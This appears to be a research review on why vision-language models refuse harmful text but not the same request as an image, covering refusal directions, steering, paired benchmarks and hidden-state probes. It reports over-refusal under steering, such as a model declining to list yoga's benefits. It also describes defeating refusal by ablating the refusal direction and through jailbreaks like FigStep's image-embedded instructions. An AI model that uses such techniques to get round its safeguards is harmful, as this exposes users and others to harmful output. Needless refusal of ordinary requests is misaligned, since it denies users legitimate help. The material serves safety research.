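# Activation steering and representation alignment for extending text refusal to images in vision-language models

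## How refusal works in a vision-language model, and two ways to extend it to images

A vision-language model joins a language model to an image encoder so that it can answer questions about images. Developers usually train the language model to refuse harmful requests before they add images, but this training often fails to carry over. Many of these models refuse a harmful request in text but comply when the same request arrives as an image, such as a picture of the written words. Researchers have tried two ways to extend this refusal to images. Activation steering changes the model's internal states while it runs. Representation alignment trains the model so that an image produces much the same internal states as matching text.

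### From image to answer

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, describe the usual design of a vision-language model as three parts in sequence. The image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors (lists of numbers). The projector, a small network, turns those vectors into tokens, the units a language model works with. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. The language backbone, which is the language model itself, takes in the image tokens alongside the tokens of the user's text and produces an answer one token at a time.

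The backbone therefore receives the picture only as tokens produced by the projector. These tokens have to be good enough for the tasks in the training data, such as describing a photo, but nothing in the design forces the tokens for a picture of a bomb to be close to those for the word "bomb". The modality gap is the distance between the representations of images and text that mean the same thing.

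Models learn to refuse largely during post-training, the stage after they have learned to predict text. This requires examples of harmful requests, and D'Incà and colleagues point out that such examples are much harder to collect with images than without. Safety training therefore mostly uses text, and most vision-language models inherit their safety from the backbone and get little safety training of their own. The inherited safety can be weak. According to *MMAligner* (2026), two models from the open LLaVA family refused fewer than 5% of harmful requests that included an image.

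### The refusal direction

The backbone is a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector called a hidden state, which the layer updates by adding to it. A token's hidden state can include information from earlier tokens, so the one at the end of a prompt can reflect the whole request. Researchers often read the hidden state there because the model is about to begin its answer.

The refusal direction is a difference between two averages of hidden states:

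d = mean(refused) − mean(accepted)

The vector d points from the average hidden state of requests the model accepted to that of requests it refused, with both averages taken at the same layer and token position. Researchers can score a new request by how far its hidden state lies along d. The refusal boundary is the score above which the model starts to refuse.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, showed that a single vector of this kind controls refusal in text models. Their method was slightly different. They subtracted the mean activation for harmless instructions from the mean for harmful ones, using 128 of each. They computed a candidate vector at every layer for each of the formatting tokens between the user's instruction and the model's answer. Then they picked the candidate that did best on separate validation prompts,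 where it had to stop refusals when removed, cause refusals when added, and otherwise change the model's behavior little. They found such a vector in each of 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters.

To remove the direction, they subtracted from each hidden state the part that lies along it:

h ← h − (h·r)r

Here h is the hidden state and r is d scaled to length one. The researchers removed the direction at every layer and every token, then gave the models 100 harmful instructions. The models normally refused nearly all of these, but without the direction they refused fewer and gave unsafe answers. Llama-3 8B, for instance, wrote a defamatory article about a president's supposed heroin addiction, which it had declined to write before. To add the direction, the researchers used h ← h + d at a single layer and tested 100 harmless instructions. Models that had answered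 these now refused them. Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

These results are strong, but a single direction doesn't fully account for refusal. Arditi and colleagues also removed the direction permanently by editing the models' weights, then tested the edited models on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The edited Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79.2% of the requests, up from 7.0% for the original. The edited Llama-2 7B reached 79.9%, but only without its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. With the system prompt, the figure was 22.6%, so something in the model could still produce refusals after the edit.

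The difference between the two recipes matters more for images than for text. A well-trained chat model refuses nearly every harmful text request and accepts nearly every harmless one, so "harmful minus harmless" and "refused minus accepted" give almost the same vector. With images, the model typically fails by accepting a harmful request, which the two recipes put in opposite groups.

Some evidence suggests where in a vision-language model this processing takes place. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026) blocked different layers of two models and measured how often attacks succeeded. The success rate rose markedly when they blocked layers 12 to 14 of Qwen2.5-VL or layers 16 to 18 of LLaVA-OneVision. This test is imprecise because blocking layers also damages whatever else they do, but a separate measurement supports the result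 for LLaVA-OneVision, where harmful and benign inputs were easiest to tell apart at layer 17. Image tokens pass through these middle layers too, so the mechanism used for text is at least available to process them.

### Harmfulness and refusal come apart

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the refusal direction is distinct from the model's estimate of how harmful a request is. They compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting tokens after the instruction. The informative cases were harmful requests the model accepted and harmless ones it refused.

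Zhao and colleagues found that, at the end of the instruction, the hidden states of harmful requests the model had accepted lay close to those of harmful requests it had refused. A few tokens later, at the end of the prompt, they lay close to those of accepted harmless requests instead. So hidden states group first by harmfulness and then by whether the model is about to refuse. A difference of means at the earlier position gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, this direction is nearly at right angles to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

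Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless instructions, so refusals alone can't show that the two differ. To separate them, Zhao and colleagues took harmless instructions, such as a request to make a cake, and appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Without steering, it answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

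A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that answering "No" to a question isn't a refusal, so the test might undermine the name "refusal direction". Zhao and colleagues replied that the name describes the direction's function, which is mostly to make the model produce words of refusal, and that it may do so in a shallow way. Any repair that adds this vector may therefore be shallow too.

The same separation helps explain some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that certain jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. *HARC* (2026) builds on this separation with a training method that links the harmfulness and refusal directions.

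### Different kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, such as missing information or a request beyond their abilities. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, the similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles.

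Yet adding any of these directions had much the same effect. The test set had 200 prompts, half of which the model should refuse, and the researchers chose them so that the unsteered model was right exactly half the time. Under strong steering, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse, depending on the direction, but also 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. Refusal of harmless requests, called over-refusal, rose in step with correct refusal. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording, with some directions producing legal or moral objections and others a terse statement of confusion.

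Removing directions gave different results. Joad and colleagues removed one direction at a time from Gemma and tested it on harmful prompts from all the categories. Removing any one category's direction overturned at most 14.1% of the refusals, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories overturned 81.1%. They conclude that refusals share a core of internal features, with more specialized features around it. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues had made the related argument in 2025 that refusal involves cones of directions, and that any direction in a cone can produce it.

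If a model still refuses some image inputs after one text refusal direction is removed, that would not prove much, because another refusal direction might be responsible. A higher refusal rate on harmful images is also hard to interpret without the rate on harmless ones.

### The two repairs

Activation steering adds a vector to the model's hidden states, or removes one, while the model runs, without changing the weights. In the simplest case, the change is h ← h + αv, where h is the hidden state, v is the vector and α sets its strength. Some methods estimate the shift that an image causes in the hidden states and subtract it, so that the later layers process the request more like text. Others add a refusal direction computed from text, so they needn't depend on a collection of harmful images. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang et al., 2025) provides a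 precedent, finding that a refusal direction from one safety-trained language works in others. Both kinds of method require access to the model's internals and a choice of layer and strength.

Representation alignment changes the model's weights instead. Training runs pairs of images and texts with the same meaning through the model and penalizes the distance between their hidden states. It might update the projector, the backbone or the image encoder. If a picture of a bomb comes to produce nearly the same hidden states as a written description of one, the refusal learned on text should apply to the picture without further training. In its purest form, this method uses no examples of refusal. If such examples are added, the model may have learned to refuse those kinds of images from the examples rather than through alignment with text.

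### What a successful repair could be doing

When a repair makes a model refuse a harmful image that it used to accept, the repair may have carried the image's meaning to the harm detector that already serves text. In that case, the detector had been missing the image, perhaps because the image tokens lay too far from the text tokens it had learned to respond to. Once the meaning reaches the detector, the model refuses as it does for text. The model should rarely refuse harmless images, since the detector can tell them apart from harmful ones.

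Alternatively, the repair might trigger refusal directly, regardless of what the model detected. This happened with the yoga question. A strong push would show up as over-refusal, but a weak one is harder to recognize because it can look selective. If harmful images already lie closer to the refusal boundary than harmless ones, the same small push can carry only the harmful ones across, even though the added vector contains no information about any particular image.

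Training could instead create a separate detector for images. It might respond to the look of a weapon, or to typed words on a plain background, without using the components that detect harmful text. Steering can't build such a detector inside the model because it doesn't change the weights. But a steering method that uses its own classifier to decide when to intervene adds a detector outside the model.

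Sending an image's meaning to the existing detector is re-routing in the full sense, because image requests then reach the refusal mechanism that already serves text. Triggering the refusal output reuses only the last step of that mechanism. A detector that works independently of the text components is a new mechanism. Some methods mix the two, such as a new image detector that feeds into the existing refusal output.

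Removing the text refusal direction from a repaired model can show whether its refusal of harmful images depends on that direction, but not how the repair works. The model would stop refusing whether the repair had carried the meaning of harm over from text to images, pushed the output towards refusal, or, as in the mixed cases, added a new detector that feeds into the old output. To separate these cases, a researcher also has to check upstream of the refusal direction whether the model now represents the image as harmful. The question that Zhao and colleagues appended to their prompts is one way to check this.

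*MMAligner* considers whether models fail to refuse simply because a request with an image conveys its harmful intent less clearly. It checks whether the models' answers addressed that intent and concludes that the safety mechanism failed rather than perception. If so, much of the meaning already reaches the model, and the failure comes later. But a model may interpret a request well enough to answer it without registering it as harmful, so the existing detector could still be missing these images.

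The same problem occurs across languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that in languages with little training data, a model can represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it. The paper uses a harmfulness direction in two ways. The score along the direction shows whether harmfulness can be read from the hidden states, and adding or removing the direction shows whether it changes refusal.

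### Earlier work on what fine-tuning changes

The question of re-routing or building came up before the work on images, in studies of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked whether fine-tuning creates new capabilities or only adjusts existing ones. They used small artificial models whose abilities they knew in advance. For example, they took a model that could count how often one letter appeared in a string and fine-tuned it to count another. If the second letter always appeared a fixed number of times more than the first, the model could keep its old counter and add a constant. They found that fine-tuning typically learned a thin "wrapper" of this kind around an old ability, and that removing a few weights or neurons could restore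 the original behavior.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied the question in a real language model, Llama-7B. They traced its ability to track which object is in which box to 72 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised accuracy on the box task from 66% to 82%, and the same 72 heads still accounted for at least 88% of the tuned models' performance, which supports the idea that fine-tuning enhances an existing mechanism. But when they searched the arithmetic-tuned models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original ones, so fine-tuning had also added many heads to the old circuit.

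Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied a case closer to safety in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They trained GPT-2 medium on pairs of toxic and non-toxic text to prefer the non-toxic version. The model's toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the weights that promote toxic words hardly changed. Instead, training produced small shifts across many layers that kept hidden states away from the regions where those weights become active. The researchers could easily undo this effect.

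All of this evidence favors re-use, but partly because of the tasks studied. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) noted that earlier studies had often chosen tasks the original model could already do. They instead chose arithmetic problems that their models were initially poor at. Fine-tuning mostly kept the same components but rewired the connections between them, which changed two to three times as much. They describe the result as a new circuit. A vision-language model fits both patterns. Its backbone is already good at refusing harmful text, which should favor re-use, but the model starts out poor at handling harmful images.

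Refusal seems to change more in post-training than some other properties. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after post-training. The direction that separates true from false statements stayed nearly the same, but the refusal direction did not. Adding the post-trained model's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request in the test, while adding the base model's refusal direction made it refuse only 8%.

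*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), the most recent study in this line, examines a behavior other than refusal, in which a model drops a correct answer because the prompt hints at a wrong one. It found that the attention heads behind this behavior exist before any post-training, and that about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing hints, were enough to activate them in chat format. The researchers also swapped attention patterns in six middle layers between two successive training stages of the same model. For one type of hint, this moved each version's response 61% to 73% of the way to the other's. The circuit played only a modest role outside multiple-choice questions, and the study didn't involve images. But the same kind of swap between versions of a vision-language model from before and after alignment training could show which layers carry a newly learned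 refusal.

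## Tests that give the same harmful request as text and as an image

Researchers usually measure how much refusal fails to carry over from text to images with a paired test. They give the same model a harmful request as plain text and again in a form that includes an image. If both versions really ask for the same thing and the model refuses the text more often, the gap in refusal rates is the part of text refusal that a repair might restore. Published gaps range from more than 80 percentage points to roughly zero. Some of that range comes from differences between models, but a good deal comes from what the researchers put in the image and how they counted refusals.

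### Three kinds of image request

The closest image equivalent of a text request is rendered text, a picture of the same words, because a model that can read the picture gets everything in the text version. The FigStep jailbreak puts a harmful instruction in an image and uses the accompanying text to ask the model to interpret it.

In a split request, the image supplies information that the text leaves out. For example, "How do I make the object in this image?" is harmful if the image shows a bomb instead of a cake. Researchers can write a text-only version of such a request, but doing so makes explicit an intent that the original only implied.

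Picture-only harm involves no harmful request in words, as when a user asks for a description of a gory photo. *MMAligner* excludes this case because a backbone that never learned to refuse something has no refusal mechanism to reactivate. The same limit applies to any repair that only extends text refusal to images.

### Photographs and their captions

*Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early large-scale test using 20,531 images from two public datasets. One dataset covers alcohol, cigarettes, guns, knives and insulting gestures, and the other covers blood and pornography. A vision-language model captioned each image. The researchers then gave three models either the image or the caption and told them to describe its harmful content. A separate language model, LLaMA-2-7B, judged whether each answer was toxic,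 and every non-toxic answer counted as a successful defense.

Qwen-VL-Chat defended against 86.9% of the gun captions but only 5.7% of the gun images. For LLaVA-1.6, the figures were 51.9% and 2.0%. None of the three models reached 6% on images in any of the seven categories. Xu and colleagues also tested each model's backbone alone on the captions, and its results were within 3 points of the full model's. Adding vision therefore left text refusal almost intact but didn't extend it to images.

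The test is less convincing as evidence of danger. Most people would want a model to describe a photo of a cigarette, so Qwen-VL-Chat's defense success rate of 82.8% on cigarette captions looks more like over-refusal than safety. Its rate on captions about blood was only 33.9%. Part of the gap between text and images is therefore excessive caution that didn't carry over to images, and that part doesn't need fixing. The captions may also have made the harmful object more prominent than it was in the photo.

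### Matched requests on newer models

*MMAligner* tests more relevant requests. It reports refusal rates for 972 pairs from MM-SafetyBench, a public collection of harmful requests that exist both as text and as text with an image.

| Model | Text only | With image | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 41.6% | 0.6% | 40.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 30.4% | 4.0% | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 82.0% | 49.8% | 32.2 |
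| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 76.2% | 49.3% | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0% | 57.0% | 26.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.0% | 46.9% | 22.1 |

Refusal rates fell by an average of 31.6 points on the four open models when the requests were given as images instead of text, and by nearly as much on the two commercial models. A repair that only carries text refusal over to images shouldn't raise a model's refusal rate on images much above its rate on text, which for LLaVA was only 42%.

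To check that the image versions weren't just vaguer, the researchers had GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash compare the two versions of each harmful request. The judges found the same intent in 97% and 98% of pairs, but this is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest, because they saw only the text part of the image version. In one of the study's examples, the text tells the model that a phrase at the bottom of the image names an activity, then adds "List steps in detail to perform this activity". Without the image, a judge can't tell whether the activity is something harmful, such as installing hidden cameras, or something harmless.

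A second check looked at the answers the models gave when they didn't refuse. GPT-5.4-mini compared each answer with the original text request and judged that between 83% (for LLaVA) and 98% (for Qwen2.5-VL) addressed it at least partly. This is better evidence that the models understood the request, since a model can hardly give instructions for hiding a camera without working out what the user wanted. However, "partly" includes related but incomplete content. Only 25% of LLaVA-NeXT's answers fully addressed the request, compared with 70% for Qwen2.5-VL and 80% for Llama. For Qwen2.5-VL and Llama, at least, a failure to understand probably doesn't explain the fall in refusals.

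The absolute rates are also somewhat uncertain. LLaVA's 0.6% is about six refusals in 972 requests, but in a later experiment the same unmodified model refused 25.4% of 772 requests from the same set, or about 196. Something besides the requests must have changed, perhaps the prompt format or the scoring. With the higher figure, LLaVA's refusal rate would fall by 16 points instead of 41.

### Separating the image from the question

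In most paired tests the wording changes along with the image, so it's unclear which one affects refusal. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, varied the two independently. For each of 472 harmful requests, they combined eight image conditions with three types of question. The image could be absent, blank, random noise, an ordinary photo, a picture of a harmful scene, or the request itself in one of three styles of lettering. The question could be the harmful request, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity shown. Ten models each answered about 11,300 prompts, and GPT-4o judged whether they had refused.

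The table gives refusal rates for four of the 24 combinations.

| Model | Harmful question, no image | Harmful question, harmful picture | Neutral question, rendered text | Neutral question, harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 76.9% | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 95.6% | 72.3% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 98.1% | 95.1% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 96.8% | 97.6% | 88.7% |
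| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 98.1% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 97.5% | 93.9% | 50.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 91.5% | 89.2% | 57.8% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9% | 87.4% | 87.1% | 55.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 89.1% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 67.8% | 61.7% | 10.4% |

When the text of the question was harmful, adding an image had little effect on whether most models refused. Qwen2.5-VL was an exception. It sometimes switched from refusing to complying, and in about half of those cases it mentioned the image first. Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often with any image attached, even a blank one.

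The results for the neutral question matter most, because all the harmful content is then in the image. Averaged over the ten models, refusal falls from 93% for plain text to 88% for rendered text and 65% for pictures of harmful scenes. Every model refused rendered text more often than pictures. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on how much harmful text the model can read off the image. The small drop for rendered text agrees with *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, 2026), in which rendering harmful requests as images raised the attack success rate by 7 points on average.

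The larger loss for pictures is harder to interpret. A picture of a camera on a wall doesn't show whether anyone consented to it, so when a model explains how to mount one, it may have overlooked the harm, or the picture may not have shown any. Some of those 28 points therefore reflect information missing from the pictures, which no change to the model can recover.

The choice of requests also matters. Li and colleagues kept only those that at least eight of the ten models refused as text, which removed about half of the 992 candidates. This filter left clear-cut requests and excluded borderline ones, where an image might change whether a model refuses. That may partly explain why Qwen2.5-VL lost 32 points in *MMAligner* but only 12 in Li and colleagues' test with rendered text.

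A model should almost never refuse a harmless question that is unrelated to the image. All ten models refused under 7% of these questions when no image was present, but between 4% and 42% when the image showed a harmful scene. Ordinary photos often had much the same effect, so the higher refusal rates don't necessarily mean the models noticed the harm. Qwen2.5-VL refused 18.4% of harmless questions with an ordinary photo and 18.6% with a harmful picture, and Gemma refused slightly more with the ordinary photo. Qwen3-VL-32B showed the clearest sign of reacting to the harm itself, refusing 8.8% with an ordinary photo and 24.8% with a harmful picture.

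Two further studies test requests whose harm is split between text and image. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) pairs the same unsafe image and underlying intent with either openly harmful or innocent wording. Models reliably refuse the openly harmful wording but fail when the risk is spread across the text and the image. In *CSR-Bench*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) built requests in which neither the picture nor the words are worrying alone. They used Gemini to merge each pair into a single sentence with the same meaning, then compared 16 models on the two versions. The models often did worse on the image version, but they didn't do well on the merged sentences either. They struggle with implied harm whether or not there is an image, and a repair can't extend text refusal to images when the model doesn't refuse the text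 version.

### The effect of attaching any image

If ordinary photos can raise refusal, any image might, whatever it shows. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Uncontrolled Variable* by attaching the same blank white image to every prompt and leaving the text unchanged. On harmless prompts that sound harmful, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% without the image and 63% with it. Refusal rose from 12% to 46% in GPT-4o mini and from 11% to 34% in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but hardly changed in Gemini 2.5 Flash. On plainly neutral prompts, refusal changed by 2 points or less in three of the four models, so the image mainly raised refusal on sensitive topics.

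Several follow-up tests rule out simple explanations for the increase in refusals. A line drawing had a similar effect to the blank image. In Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a black image raised the refusal rate 22 points more than a white one of the same size. Telling the three affected models to ignore the image removed only 6 to 12 points of the increase. Longer input isn't the cause, at least in the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. A large blank image raised its refusal rate from 54% to 86%, but padding the prompt with the same number of text tokens left it at 54%.

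The direction of the effect depends on the model. Qwen3-VL-8B became much more cautious, while Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 showed no significant change. Pixtral 12B became less safe. A blank image raised the share of harmful requests it answered harmfully from 48% to 81%. LLaVA-1.5 showed a similar increase of 39 points.

That last number makes the paired tests harder to interpret, because LLaVA-1.5 is also the model whose refusal rate fell by 41 points in *MMAligner*. Much of that fall may come from having any image attached, with the content of the image adding little. The figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the two studies used different requests, and one counted harmful answers while the other counted refusals.

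Li and colleagues also tested the text request with a blank image, which is a fairer baseline than text alone. GLM-4.1V refused 79.2% of the harmful questions without an image but 71.8% with a blank one, so its drop in refusals on rendered text shrinks from 17.5 points to about 10. Qwen3-VL-2B refuses more often when given a blank image, so its drop grows from 13 points to 23. Comparing it with plain text alone would understate how badly it handles the content of an image.

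The same effect complicates tests of over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues found almost no change on neutral prompts in most models, so a fix could pass a check on plainly harmless images and still make models refuse legitimate questions about privacy or self-harm.

### What counts as a refusal

Refusal isn't always the best response to an image that contains harmful text. In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) asked 18 models only to describe images containing harmful written instructions. GPT-4.1 refused 70% of the time and GPT-5 refused 3%. If refusals counted as successes, GPT-4.1 would rank far higher, but Ren and colleagues treat them as errors because the user's request was harmless. They prefer "safe completion", in which the model describes the image and warns about the dangerous text without passing on operational details. The best model, GPT-5-Nano, did this only 12.9% of the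 time.

The task greatly affects refusal rates, even within one model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 21% of the rendered instructions when asked to describe them, but 79% in the crossed benchmark, which asked for the steps. The two tests used different images and judges, but the gap makes sense because describing a dangerous instruction is less harmful than explaining how to carry it out. The very low refusal rates in the photograph test, which only asked for descriptions, are therefore weak evidence of how often those models would help someone act on a picture.

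A model can also fail to refuse without giving a harmful answer. *MMAligner* also scored answers with Llama Guard, a safety classifier. On VLGuard, another set of unsafe image prompts, the unmodified LLaVA refused only 8% of the time, but Llama Guard classified 95% of its answers as harmless. Either Llama Guard misses many harmful answers, or most of the answers counted as failures were harmless.

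Tests also need a way to recognize refusals, and the simplest is to search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) measures over-refusal with a phrase list that also includes "self-care" and "harm reduction". Helpful answers can contain those words, so the paper treats its results as upper bounds. Phrase lists can also miss refusals. When Li and colleagues disabled a small set of neurons in Gemma-4-31B, its refusal rate on one test fell by 23.5 points when measured with the phrase list, but by only 2 points when judged by GPT-4o. The model still refused but had mostly stopped using the stock phrases.

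Model judges handle wording better, but their instructions differ. The judge in *MMAligner* counts generic information as a refusal if it doesn't fulfil the request. The judge in *Compositional Unalignment* counts a reply to the innocent reading of an ambiguous request as an answer. If a model responds to a request about hidden cameras with advice on ordinary security cameras, its response could therefore count as a refusal in one study and an answer in the other. Zhang and colleagues applied three judges to their results and found effects in the same direction and of roughly the same size with each, though they could check only about 50 answers per condition against human ratings.

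Using the same judge throughout a paired test cancels out its errors only if they are equally common for text and images, and they may not be. The judging instructions in *MMAligner* also count a bare description of the image as a refusal, and a model can give such a description only when there is an image. This would make the original gap look smaller than it is, and could also make a fix look more effective than it is. After the training that the study proposes, LLaVA-NeXT responded to a request for steps to install hidden cameras by describing the security camera in the picture, without refusing.

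## Measurements of where image requests lie in the model's hidden states

Paired tests measure how much refusal a model loses when a request includes an image. To find where in the model this loss occurs, researchers have compared the hidden states that text and image requests produce, usually at the last token of the prompt. In several models, harmful requests with images lie further from refusal than the same requests in text. D'Incà and colleagues found what looks like the opposite in newer models, where the hidden states for both safe and harmful images point towards refusal, but much of this disagreement comes from where each study put its zero point.

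### The layers where apology words first rise

A language model picks its next word by multiplying the last layer's hidden state by a matrix that gives every word in the vocabulary a score. Applying the same matrix to an earlier layer gives a rough idea of what the model would say if it stopped there. Xu and colleagues used this to find where a refusal takes shape. For each layer j, they computed the probability P_j(x) of every word x and compared it with the layer before:

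D_j(x) = log(P_j(x) / P_{j−1}(x))

A large value means layer j made the word much more likely. The researchers looked for the first layer at which a word such as "sorry" or "apologize" rose more than any other word in the vocabulary. They took this as the point where the safety mechanism switches on.

They ran this method on harmful captions that the models had refused, and two checks support the result. First, GPT-4o marked the toxic words in each caption, and the last token's attention to those words peaked at about the same layers the method had identified. Second, the researchers blocked attention to the toxic words five layers at a time, and the models' defenses weakened most when the block covered those layers.

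One weakness is that the prompt included an instruction to reply "Sorry but I cannot..." if the input was toxic. The method may therefore have found where a model follows that instruction, which might not be where its safety training takes effect.

Xu and colleagues then compared images with their captions by averaging the hidden states of all the tokens in each and measuring the cosine similarity of the two averages. At the layers they had identified, the similarity was well below the score for the same pairs from CLIP, a separate model trained to produce similar vectors for matching images and text. They concluded that the safety layers can't capture the meaning of an image as they do the meaning of text.

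CLIP is a demanding baseline, though, because it was trained for exactly this comparison, and similarities from two different models don't share a scale. Comparing matching and mismatched image-text pairs within one model would be more informative. Averaging over all the image tokens could also hide a few that do carry the harmful content. The result is good evidence of a modality gap at these layers, but weaker evidence that the gap stops the model from refusing.

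### A later refusal signal

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, also converted hidden states into words, but they measured the strength of refusal at every layer. They collected words such as "sorry" and "unable" from models' responses to harmful requests with images. They then scored the whole vocabulary at each layer and measured how closely those scores matched a vector with 1 for every refusal word and 0 for every other word. The difference between unsafe and safe prompts grew in the middle layers and shrank towards the final layers.

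Jiang and colleagues also compared direct and indirect wordings of harmful requests. With indirect wording, the refusal signal was weaker and peaked in a later layer. Adding a generated image to an indirect request delayed the peak further, and attacks succeeded more often when the peak came late. The researchers attribute the delay to the model first having to combine the picture and the words into a request.

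However, direct harmful requests kept a strong signal across the layers even with a matching image, so an image alone doesn't delay the signal. The delay appears when the model has to work out the request, and moving part of a request into a picture makes its text less direct. This agrees with Li and colleagues' observation that most models kept refusing openly harmful text whatever image came with it.

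Jiang and colleagues found evidence that the signal can be present even when it's too weak or too late to cause a refusal. They added up its strength over the most responsive layers and used the total to detect harmful requests. In LLaVA, a randomly chosen harmful request from MM-SafetyBench scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.7% of the time. For FigStep's images of written instructions, the figure was 84.6%. Differences in wording between the harmful and harmless prompts can account for part of such high figures.

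### The shift towards the safe side

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, measured the direction in which images shift a request's hidden state. They made a text version of each image request by replacing the image with a caption. Then they trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to tell safe requests from unsafe ones using the last token's hidden state at every layer of LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4.

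In the middle layers, probes trained on text were right about 90% of the time on text and about 60% of the time on image requests. They labeled about 95% of the safe image requests as safe, but also about 70% of the unsafe ones.

In these two models, images also blurred the distinction between safe and unsafe requests. Probes trained on image requests reached only about 65%. If the errors came only from a uniform shift, in which every image moves a request the same distance towards the safe side, these probes would have done as well as the text probe did on text. A repair that only undid a uniform shift would therefore leave the distinction blurred.

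Zou and colleagues also measured the shift itself, using two differences of means:

m = mean(with image) − mean(with caption)

s = mean(safe text) − mean(unsafe text)

The vector m is the shift that images cause in the model's hidden states, and s points towards safe text, roughly opposite to the refusal direction. The cosine similarity between m and s was above 0.7 for unsafe image requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. Attaching a blank image to harmful text also shifted the hidden states towards the safe side, so the content of the picture can't account for the whole shift.

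The gap between 0.7 and 0.2 is large, but cosine similarity measures only the direction of a shift, so even a tiny shift could score 0.7. Some of the apparent shift could also come from the captions being more explicit than the images. The model saw the user's request when it wrote the captions, so it may have named dangers that the images only hinted at.

*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) supports the link between the shift and failed refusals. It derives a jailbreak direction from HADES, a set of harmful images paired with instructions, and measures how far images move requests along it. In each of three jailbreak scenarios, requests that jailbroke the model had moved further in the middle and deep layers than requests it refused. Benign requests hardly moved, which suggests that this part of the shift depends on the request as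 well as the presence of an image.

### Estimating the refusal boundary

None of these measurements shows how far a request must move before the model refuses it. *MMAligner* estimates that distance in five steps:

1. Record the last token's hidden state for safe text requests and for harmful text requests that the model refused. Choose the layer where the two groups are least similar.
2. Subtract safe states from refused ones in random pairs and find the main axis along which the differences lie. Project the difference between the two groups' means onto this axis and scale it to length one. The result, u, is a version of the refusal direction.
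3. Take 20 safe inputs and push each one along this direction by changing its hidden state at the chosen layer: h ← h + mu, where m is the size of the push.
4. For each input, use a binary search to find the smallest m that turns the model's answer into a refusal.
5. Take the median of the 20 values as the refusal boundary, τ. Using the median keeps a few unusual inputs from distorting the estimate.

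The researchers compute the direction from text alone because some models refuse too few image requests to provide a reliable average. But they repeat steps 3 to 5 separately for text and image inputs, since the push needed may differ. To place a new image request, they measure its distance along u from the average safe image request. If that distance is greater than τ, the request is inside the boundary and the model should refuse it.

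The table compares the share of harmful requests inside the boundary with the share that each model refused.

| Model | Text: inside | Text: refused | Image: inside | Image: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 31.9% | 41.6% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 31.8% | 30.4% | 0.01% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 91.6% | 82.0% | 42.6% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 89.0% | 76.2% | 51.9% | 49.3% |

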